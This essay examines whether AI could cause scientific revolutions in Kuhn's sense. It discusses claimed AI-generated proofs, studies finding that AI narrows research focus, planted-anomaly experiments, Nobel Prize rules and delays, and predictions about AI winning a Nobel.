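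More discoveries may follow if other claims hold up. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the October manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists and has not published it, so nobody else can judge the claim. Even a correct proof would change little in physics, because physicists already use the theory and its predictions agree with experiments.

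None of the confirmed results replaced a framework, partly because of how mathematicians check them. Alpöge and Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a proof that Lean accepts can't overturn the principles it starts from. It could still introduce concepts that reorganise a field, as Évariste Galois did in the nineteenth century by studying equations through their symmetries. Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof is completely different from the October one, but people will have to understand it before they can say whether it introduces such concepts.

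Another claim from 26 October comes closer to a revolution in what people believe. OpenAI says its model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions to satisfy. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. For the standard version of the puzzle, better methods need only about 1.3ⁿ, but the hypothesis says there is a number c above 1 such that no method can do better than cⁿ. Computer scientists have relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. If the disproof is right, they will have to reopen those questions, and their field will have had something like the small revolutions Kuhn described in his Postscript. But they would lose less than the phlogiston chemists did, because they always knew the hypothesis was unproved.

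Mathematicians are also arguing about what counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so code that nobody understands doesn't count as one. The number theorist Frank Calegari accepts that the Riemann hypothesis is now proved, and thinks the work of understanding it can begin. If mathematicians come to accept proofs that no person has read, AI will have helped to change the standards in their framework, though through the length and number of its proofs rather than any particular idea in them.

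## Does using AI in research make revolutions more or less likely?

Using AI might help scientists reach a revolution sooner, or it might delay one, even if AI never conceives a new framework itself. Kuhn's account suggests that if AI makes normal science faster and more precise, scientists should run into anomalies sooner and so bring their fields to a crisis sooner. But AI learns from existing work and performs best where there is plenty of data, so it could plausibly delay revolutions by drawing researchers into settled areas while anomalies elsewhere go unexamined.

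### More measurements, more anomalies

Suppose an accepted theory is wrong by an amount one tenth as large as the typical random error in a single measurement. Averaging n measurements divides the random error by √n, so the discrepancy will be about

0.1 × √n

times the remaining error. Particle physicists usually want this ratio to reach five before they claim a discovery, which here takes 2,500 measurements. A laboratory that makes ten a day needs 250 days, while an automated one that makes 1,000 a day needs two and a half. More measurements don't help with a fault in the apparatus that pushes every result the same way, so somebody would still have to rule that out.

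But scientists often know about an anomaly long before they can explain it or see it as a problem. Le Verrier reported Mercury's irregular motion in 1859, and nobody explained it correctly for 56 years. Chemists knew that metals gain weight when roasted long before this troubled them. By finding anomalies faster, AI would bring on a crisis sooner mainly in fields where too few are known to cause one, as was perhaps true of chemistry before experimenters discovered so many new gases.

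AI could also hide anomalies. A flexible neural network trained on Mercury's observed positions would learn the extra 43 seconds of arc per century and predict the planet's motion well. Nothing would look wrong, because the network has no theory for the data to contradict. Scientists can avoid this by testing the network against the accepted theory on new observations. If the network reliably predicts them better, the theory has probably left something out.

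### What Hao and colleagues measured

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The study examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to identify papers that used AI in the research. It found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total, and its choices agreed well with those of human experts.

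Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

Their papers covered less ground as a group. To measure this, Hao and colleagues mapped papers by subject, as Ntounis and colleagues did for the Higgs mechanism, with a list of 768 numbers for each paper's position. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is the distance from the batch's average position, c, to the paper furthest from it:

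knowledge extent = the largest value of |pᵢ − c|

where pᵢ is the position of each paper. If each position were a single number and four papers lay at 0, 1, 2 and 9, the average would be 3 and the extent 6. The median extent for AI papers was 4.63% smaller than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another's work than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topic without building on each other's work. In their analysis, funding and earlier impact explained almost nothing about why AI use was concentrated in certain topics, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal.

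The 4.63% figure is the gap between AI papers and other papers. Science as a whole could hardly have shrunk by that much, because fewer than one paper in 100 used AI. Science covers less ground only if AI draws scientists away from other topics, rather than adding to the work they already do. The topics with the most data may also have been close together already, in which case AI papers would look narrow even if AI hadn't changed what anyone chose to study. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that they miss AI use that papers don't mention. Most of the AI in their sample was also much older than today's agents, and it included many programs for sorting data into categories or recognising images.

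A narrower focus might not prevent revolutions. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) says this narrowing doesn't have to be a bad thing, and in Kuhn's account, detailed work on a small range of problems exposes anomalies.

Knowledge extent also measures a paper's subject rather than its framework. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity dealt with the electrodynamics of moving bodies, as Lorentz's work had. It would probably have been placed close to Lorentz's papers on such a map and added almost nothing to the measured extent of physics. To find out whether AI delays revolutions, researchers would have to count how often scientists who use it report and then pursue results that conflict with a theory, which Hao and colleagues did not do.

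### Do newer studies agree?

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, examined more than 227 million works from 46 fields. They identified AI papers in a different way and also found them concentrated in fewer topics. AI-based work relied more on conventional statistical methods than other work did, which they take as a sign that AI has not changed how most fields reason. Their findings support the narrowing result, but both groups took their papers mainly from the same database, OpenAlex, so both results may share its errors.

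Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, seem to have found the opposite. They rated over a million papers for creativity, defined as novelty combined with usefulness (measured by citations). AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. Some of this advantage may come from the extra citations that AI papers receive.

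Both results can be true. A paper that uses a neural network to read heart scans can score well on a measure of novelty because it combines cardiology with computer science, but a thousand such papers can cover much the same ground. Ding and colleagues also found that papers applying existing AI tools mostly recombined known ideas, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new phrases. New phrases are a rough sign of new concepts, which revolutions need, so how scientists use AI may matter more than whether they use it.

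The evidence of narrowing is clearer for agents that propose research themselves. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave sets of five related papers to five types of agent and asked for original ideas. They told one type to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". The agents produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. On average, ideas within the same area were 7.5% closer together than human papers. This pattern appeared in all 12 fields except mathematics. About 90% of the ideas included a method not in the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new question.

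Tang and Yang also found that the agents' ideas stayed closer to the starting papers than later human papers did. That comparison is a little unfair because the agents had to build on all five starting papers, whereas a human paper counted if it cited just one, and it might have borrowed a technique from that paper for a quite different purpose. The 10.5% figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for human papers, since most normal science answers questions that somebody has already asked. Four of the five language models were fairly small, but the largest, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas, so a stronger model doesn't automatically produce a wider range.

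AI could also make anomalies disappear from the published record. Sometimes an anomaly is the absence of an expected effect, as when Michelson and Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that the share of papers claiming only significant results was falling until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then rose sharply in medicine and social science. The timing suggests that language models played a part, but a model could drop a negative result while polishing an abstract, without affecting the research itself. Most negative results also don't contradict any scientific framework.

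AI's effect on scientific revolutions may change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills the gaps between things scientists already know. Moderately good AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. Once AI can fill much wider gaps, scientists gain more by exploring, because each distant result lets the AI work out a great deal in between. If Gans is right, stronger systems could have the opposite effect to the one seen in data from weaker systems. The models are theoretical, though, and nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for this change to happen.

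### Hypernormal science

Alvin Djajadikerta (2026) makes the narrowing argument in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. He warns of "hypernormal science", in which scientists keep getting better at prediction within current models but lose the ability to ask new kinds of questions. AI systems mostly learn by reducing their errors on data that people have already organised, so they inherit the concepts used to organise it. Systems that carry out whole research projects also tend to judge their own ideas by how well those ideas fit existing science, which counts against a new framework just as Kuhn's criterion of consistency does.

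Djajadikerta's main historical example is William Farr, who recorded cholera deaths in London in 1849. Farr believed that bad air caused the disease, and he found that deaths were most common in low-lying districts, where he thought bad air would collect. The real reason was that these districts were closer to the polluted Thames. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak well but could never have arrived at the idea of a microbe in the water.

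The example doesn't show that better prediction leads scientists away from the right question. Farr's tables also listed where each district got its water, and statisticians who reanalysed them in 2004 found that the water supply had its own effect on the death rate. A program that looked for the best predictors might therefore have identified the water supply. The physician John Snow linked the deaths to water without identifying a microbe. In 1854 he compared houses in the same parts of London that bought water from two different companies. Customers of the company that used a dirty stretch of the Thames died at more than eight times the rate of the other company's customers. Snow used the same official death records as everybody else, but he knew which comparison to make because he already suspected the water. This supports Djajadikerta's view that questions matter more than data.

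Apart from such cases, his evidence that hypernormal science has begun is the study by Hao and colleagues, which isn't strong enough to support that claim. His point about how automated systems judge their own ideas is stronger, because that cause of narrowing would remain even if AI had unlimited data.

### Who sets the agenda?

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares AI-driven science to the replacement of craftsmen by factories. He expects a flood of incremental results and fears that paradigm shifts will become rarer, because the systems doing the research work within existing frameworks. But incremental work doesn't by itself prevent revolutions in Kuhn's account, and more of it would do so only if it crowded out something they depend on.

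Jeannot suggests how that could happen. The American government's Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by linking AI with the supercomputers of its national laboratories. A few officials and companies set its priorities, which leave out climate science. As such projects come to dominate research, questions outside their plans will be slower to study and harder to fund. Nobody planned the discoveries of penicillin or the cosmic microwave background. Jeannot also worries that if copies of one model propose a hypothesis, design the experiment and analyse the result, they may all share a mistaken assumption that nothing in the process will expose. A framework consists largely of shared assumptions, so there is good reason to expect such systems to explain anomalies away.

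His essay contains no new data on any of this. It also lists freedom from confirmation bias and the blind spots of particular disciplines as advantages of AI, which is hard to reconcile with his warning about shared blind spots.

### Could AI widen the search instead?

The philosopher Steve Fuller, in *The next scientific revolution won’t come from scientists*, hopes AI will make it unnecessary to wait for a crisis before a revolution. Most published research goes unread, and he thinks generative AI could search all of it and give the results to non-experts. This would fit Kuhn's observation that newcomers make many of the revolutions.

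Some evidence suggests that unread papers contain discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood, while another described the opposite changes in people with Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. The two groups of scientists didn't cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. Language models are good at this kind of search. GPT-5, for example, found forgotten solutions to Erdős's problems. But Swanson's discovery didn't change medicine's framework, and Fuller's hope that such searches will produce a revolution has not yet been fulfilled.

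Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, expect AI to widen the range of theories that scientists can consider. A physicist has time to work through only a few possible theories of gravity and chooses them by intuition. Groups of AI agents could generate many more and test them against data. Several of these researchers helped build such a system, Denario, and report that it found hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of an unphysical kind of particle.

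Denario worked on a class of theories that physicists had already defined. A single demonstration by people involved in the project also can't show that AI widens science in general. Jimenez and colleagues leave new conceptual frames to human scientists. They also warn that methods will become more alike when many groups consult the same models, so they ask funders to support unusual approaches. Their hope depends on whether institutions prevent the narrowing that Djajadikerta and Jeannot fear.

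### An experiment with planted anomalies

Djajadikerta proposes running separate populations of AI agents under different research conditions, since nobody can make two copies of a real laboratory. James Evans, who worked on the *Nature* study, has called for AI systems tuned to surprise, according to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*. An experiment combining these ideas could test whether AI's precision or its tendency to favor plentiful data affects revolutions more.

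Researchers could simulate a world in which gravity follows Newton's law near each star but departs from it far away. They would teach AI agents Newton's law and make observations easy and plentiful near the stars but difficult and scarce far away. They would also plant faults in some instruments, so that these faults caused most of the discrepancies. They would reward some groups of agents for accurate predictions on problems the agents chose, and instruct other groups to look for conflicts with the theory. Half the groups of each kind would get much more precise instruments. The researchers would then record when each group noticed the real anomaly, whether it pursued the anomaly, and whether it found the right law.

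If precision alone can cause a crisis, better instruments should help even agents rewarded for prediction. But if the attraction of plentiful data outweighs this effect, those agents would use them near the stars, where they already predict well, and only agents looking for conflicts would benefit.

Training may be able to make agents more exploratory. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained to generate original research ideas. Its score for covering seven broad types of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943 (1 is presumably an even spread). The gain was smaller without a step early in training that sometimes replaced the model's choices with less familiar ones. But producing varied proposals is much easier than judging correctly which anomaly matters.

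Searching for anomalies also produces false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 discrepancies are real anomalies, and that a system flags 90% of the real ones and 5% of the rest. It will flag about 54, of which only four or five are real, so scientists would have to investigate about 12 for each real anomaly. Kuhn thought scientists were sensible to leave most anomalies alone for much the same reason. AI could make it worthwhile to examine many more if it also made them easy to check, which is more likely when the cause is a mistake in a calculation than when it is a fault in a telescope.

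## Who would recognise an AI breakthrough, and when is one expected?

In Kuhn's account, a revolution isn't complete until a scientific community has adopted the new framework and changed how its scientists work. An AI system could therefore propose a correct theory without causing a revolution, because they might ignore the theory or be unable to use it.

### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

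Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Kuhn quoted the remark but thought most scientists can be persuaded sooner or later. The chemical revolution supports Kuhn, since nearly all chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within a decade, too quickly for the deaths of older chemists to explain the change.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. From nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists, they picked out the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They took the papers each star had published as senior author in the last five years of life, and used software to find other papers on similar subjects. Each paper and its relatives counted as a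 subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields. For comparison, they matched these with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive and had published similar papers in the same journals and years. The estimated effect of a death is roughly

effect = (change in the dead stars' subfields) − (change in the matched subfields)

After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so a subfield with 100 papers a year would grow to about 105. Non-collaborators' increase was largest among the most influential work. They published about 38% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1%, but no more of the least-cited ones.

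Most of these authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer ideas from outside it. The stars don't seem to have kept them out deliberately, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on government grant panels and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. The increase was about 13% where the star had been cited more than the median star, and about 4% in the other subfields.

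This is good evidence that eminent people affect which ideas a field explores, but it concerns normal science. The newcomers' papers did not seem to radically disrupt their subfields, as measured by the disruption index. Earlier studies of actual paradigm shifts found little sign that established scientists accept them later than novices do. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists lose too much by ignoring a successful new paradigm, but can resist a smaller change for years.

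### Could scientists adopt a theory they can't follow?

An AI system has no career to harm by contradicting a famous scientist, although the people who choose its tasks and put their names on its papers could harm theirs. Because a language model's training covers many fields, it might also draw on knowledge from other fields, as the successful outsiders did. But those outsiders could also give talks, answer objections and train students, and Planck's new generation can grow up with a theory only if somebody can teach it to them.

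Unfamiliar ideas may also do worst in the most united fields. In subfields of the most-cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 22% where existing research was spread across topics, but by only about 7% where it was tightly clustered. The difference was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint. If it is real, a machine's theory would be hardest to introduce where researchers agree most about their field's purpose, which is also where a revolution would change the most.

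People sometimes accept things they don't fully understand. Go players copied AlphaGo's moves because the moves won games, and physicists use quantum mechanics while disagreeing about what it means. A machine's theory could spread this way if it predicted well. Kuhn thought students learn a paradigm mainly from solved problems, so an AI could help scientists learn its theory by producing hundreds of worked examples. But scientists could also use the theory for years just to calculate answers, without changing the questions they ask, which would be useful but not a revolution in Kuhn's sense.

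Somebody also has to notice that the theory matters. In an interview for *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026), Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize, compared unrecognised discoveries to the Vikings' voyage to America. Leif Erikson got there centuries before Columbus, but his report changed little. An important theory that an AI published among thousands of mediocre ones could go unnoticed in the same way.

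### Whose discovery would it be?

In April 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said top scientists had told the company that two of its new models produced good and useful novel ideas. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, predicted that experts would not agree about such claims any time soon.

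Its main reason was that correct new results are fairly easy to produce, for example by combining known facts, but important ones are much harder. Researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion, so some experts would call an AI's idea groundbreaking while others would call it obvious. Researchers also pass ideas back and forth with a model, so it can be hard to work out afterwards how much credit the model deserves.

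The RAND commentary predicted that AI would succeed most easily in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. This was a good prediction, but establishing that a result is important turned out to be less of a problem there than RAND feared. Mathematicians agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was important long before an AI worked on it, so nobody can dismiss a proof of it as unimportant. A new framework usually lacks this advantage, because it changes which problems people consider important, as Lavoisier's chemistry did.

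The prediction about credit has been more accurate, as the disputes over the Navier–Stokes proof and Claude's enzyme system show. Companies could settle some of these disputes by publishing complete records of what a model received and produced. They could also run the model again without the disputed material. Repeating the discovery would show that the material was not essential, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

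RAND's commentary also described a more convincing kind of discovery, a conceptual idea that makes people say "I get it now" and lets them build on it. Its examples were natural selection and curved spacetime. This reasonably describes what makes a revolution succeed, but it combines having an idea with explaining it. A machine could have the idea and leave people to explain it, as mathematicians are now trying to do with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

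### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, has asked researchers to build AI scientists that can carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050 (Kitano, 2021, *Nobel Turing Challenge*). The prize is a symbol of the level he has in mind, and he wants a continuous flow of discoveries rather than one lucky success.

The challenge requires much more autonomy than most current systems have. An AI scientist would have to choose its research topics, form hypotheses, and plan and run experiments. It would also have to publish its results and explain its reasoning, the work's importance and its possible implications for society. Kitano contrasts this with Adam, a robot that Ross King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam formed hypotheses about which genes produce certain enzymes and tested them without human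 help. Kitano calls it automated rather than autonomous because people had designed the problem and the procedure in detail.

Kitano expects AI scientists to work differently from people. Human scientists usually look for the most important discovery within reach, but an important discovery may depend on several earlier ones that look worthless. He therefore wants machines to generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, including ones that seem unimportant, and he cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a search can do better without human preferences. He accepts that science is much less well defined than Go, so he suggests starting with molecular biology, where many hypotheses have the same form, such as "molecule A acts on molecule B".

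One of his examples is Shinya Yamanaka's discovery of how to turn ordinary cells back into stem cells, which won him a share of the 2012 prize in medicine. Yamanaka's laboratory started with 24 genes and found that four of them were enough. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations of 24 genes, but the team narrowed them down by leaving out one gene at a time. A machine could plausibly do that search, but someone had already decided that adult cells might be able to revert and that these 24 genes were worth trying.

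To judge success, Kitano refers to the Feigenbaum test, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum's variation on the Turing test. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Feigenbaum's version, the judge is an expert who questions both about a specialised field. Kitano says the challenge will be practically achieved when the Nobel committee has reason to worry that it could be confused about who or what its candidates are. He imagines an AI that publishes under an invented scientist's name, much as the unknown inventor of Bitcoin published as Satoshi Nakamoto.

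This would be a better test of whether a machine can pass for a scientist than of whether it is autonomous. A company could secretly have people choose the problems and correct the machine's mistakes, and the committee would see the same papers. Kitano admits that complete autonomy may be impossible, because the owner's intentions will influence what the system does. It would be more useful to measure how much people had to intervene and at which stages. The challenge also doesn't require the discovery to replace a framework.

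### Could the committee give a machine the prize?

The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow at most three people to share a prize and exclude work by anyone who has died. Each awarding body may decide whether its own prize can go to an institution. The Nobel Foundation's *Special regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* allow this, but its *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences*, which cover physics and chemistry, have no such clause. Every science laureate so far has been a person. None of these rules mentions machines, but on any ordinary reading an AI system can't win. The awarding bodies can propose changes to the statutes, so this need not be permanent.

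The committee could instead honour the people behind the system, as it did for AlphaFold, when it chose two people although the main paper had more than 30 authors. The choice could be harder for an autonomous discovery, because those who trained the model, those who ran it and those who confirmed the result might all have a claim. If the machine had chosen the problem and found the answer by itself, none of them would have made the discovery in the usual sense.

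Scientists would have to recognise the work before the committee could reward it. An eligible nominator, such as a previous laureate or a professor at a selected university, must propose it in writing, and nobody may nominate themselves. Experience or expert scrutiny must also have shown that the work is important. *Science and prizes* argues that committees avoid risk by waiting for the wider community's approval, and that this discourages work that challenges a paradigm.

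The wait is long. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reports that almost half of laureates now wait more than 20 years after their discovery. Over the past decade or so the average was 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine. Physics Today's *The Nobel Prize delay* fitted the delay with

delay = c × e^(αt)

where t is time in years, c is a constant and α is the rate of growth. For physics α was 0.012, which means that the delay doubles about every 58 years. For chemistry and medicine it was 0.008, which gives about 87 years. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since the dead can't win.

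At the average delay in chemistry, a discovery would have to date from about 2020 to win a Nobel Prize by 2050. Kitano's goal is therefore much harder to meet if he means the prize itself rather than work that deserves one. Some prizes come quickly. AlphaFold's developers won four years after its success in the CASP contest, and Yamanaka won six years after his main paper. But both had produced something that other laboratories could use immediately. A new theory may take much longer to confirm, as the Higgs mechanism did. Robert Brout, who proposed it with François Englert, died two years before Englert and Higgs received the prize.

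### Who expects what, and when?

People who talk about AI winning a Nobel Prize may mean any of these events:

- Scientists win a prize for work in which AI was important. This happened in 2024.
- An AI system makes a prize-worthy discovery on its own, including the choice of problem.
- An AI system proposes a new framework, and scientists adopt it.

Autonomy and revolutionary science can occur separately, so they aren't successive stages. An AI could find an excellent drug autonomously without changing any scientific framework. It could also suggest a revolutionary new framework while a physicist directed its work.

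Most of the predictions below come from Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, published in October 2025, and from Grove's interviews in July 2026. Two come from public events. For *Nobel laureates in Dubai*, Kumar (2026) spoke to Duncan Haldane, who shared the 2016 physics prize. The Korean newspaper report *노벨상 석학들이 본 AI시대* ("The AI era as Nobel laureates see it"; 유, 2026) covers a September 2026 discussion in Seoul that included Brian Schmidt, who shared the 2011 physics prize, and Craig Mello, who shared the 2006 prize in medicine.

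| Who | What the prediction is about | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroaki Kitano | Autonomous AI wins a Nobel Prize | By 2050, as a goal |
| Ross King | AI becomes good enough to win Nobel Prizes | Almost certain, in 10 to 50 years |
| Sam Rodriques | AI makes a Nobel-worthy discovery | By 2030 at the latest |
| Michael Levitt | Robots carry out all experiments, which people design | In less than 10 years |
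| Craig Mello | AI runs whole research programmes and could receive the prize | No date |
| Omar Yaghi | AI matters more than people in prize-winning research | Not in his lifetime |
| Duncan Haldane | AI makes unexpected discoveries | "Not at all clear" that it can |
| Brian Schmidt | AI asks and pursues its own questions | A new era for science, but no prize for the AI |

Several of these people disagree less than it seems. Levitt, a 2013 chemistry laureate, is talking about laboratory work, so he and Yaghi, a 2025 chemistry laureate who expects people to keep the main role, could both be right. Schmidt and Mello mostly disagree about what a prize is for. Schmidt thinks people must take responsibility for what AI does, while Mello points out that the prize honours discoveries and sees no reason to exclude an AI that makes one.

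King and Rodriques disagree more substantially about timing. Both have a stake in the answer, since King helps to organise Kitano's challenge and Rodriques runs FutureHouse, which built Robin. Rodriques expects the breakthrough in materials science or in diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the need is obvious. That makes his date easier to believe than a similar prediction for a new framework, but a treatment would have to work in patients, and trials alone could take most of the time until 2030.

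A test that the article describes helps explain why autonomy is difficult. Doug Downey and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found that 57 AI agents could complete particular research tasks about 70% of the time, but whole projects only 1% of the time. If a project had 13 steps and each succeeded independently 70% of the time, the chance of completing all of them would be

0.7¹³ ≈ 1%

With a success rate of 95% per step, the chance would be about 51%. Real steps aren't independent, and an agent can sometimes go back and fix a mistake, but the calculation shows how a moderate gain in reliability could greatly increase autonomy. The test is also more than a year old, and agents have improved a lot since, so it is weak evidence against the early dates.

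Haldane's doubts have held up only in part. He said that language models basically tell people what is already known, but the new mathematical proofs contradict this. He also said that the best discoveries are often accidents. The discovery of plastics that conduct electricity, which won the 2000 chemistry prize, is an example from Kitano's paper. It began when a researcher in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical and produced a strange film. A robot could produce this sort of accident by deliberately trying a thousand times the usual concentration, but an AI would still have to recognise, as Shirakawa did, that the result was worth investigating.

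None of these predictions gives a date for a new framework, perhaps partly because it is hard to say when one has arrived. But forecasters could look for visible changes in a scientific community's practice. For example, crystallographers changed their definition of a crystal ten years after Shechtman saw his forbidden pattern. Forecasters could ask when a scientific body will first change a basic definition because of something an AI proposed, and separately how much of the work people did.
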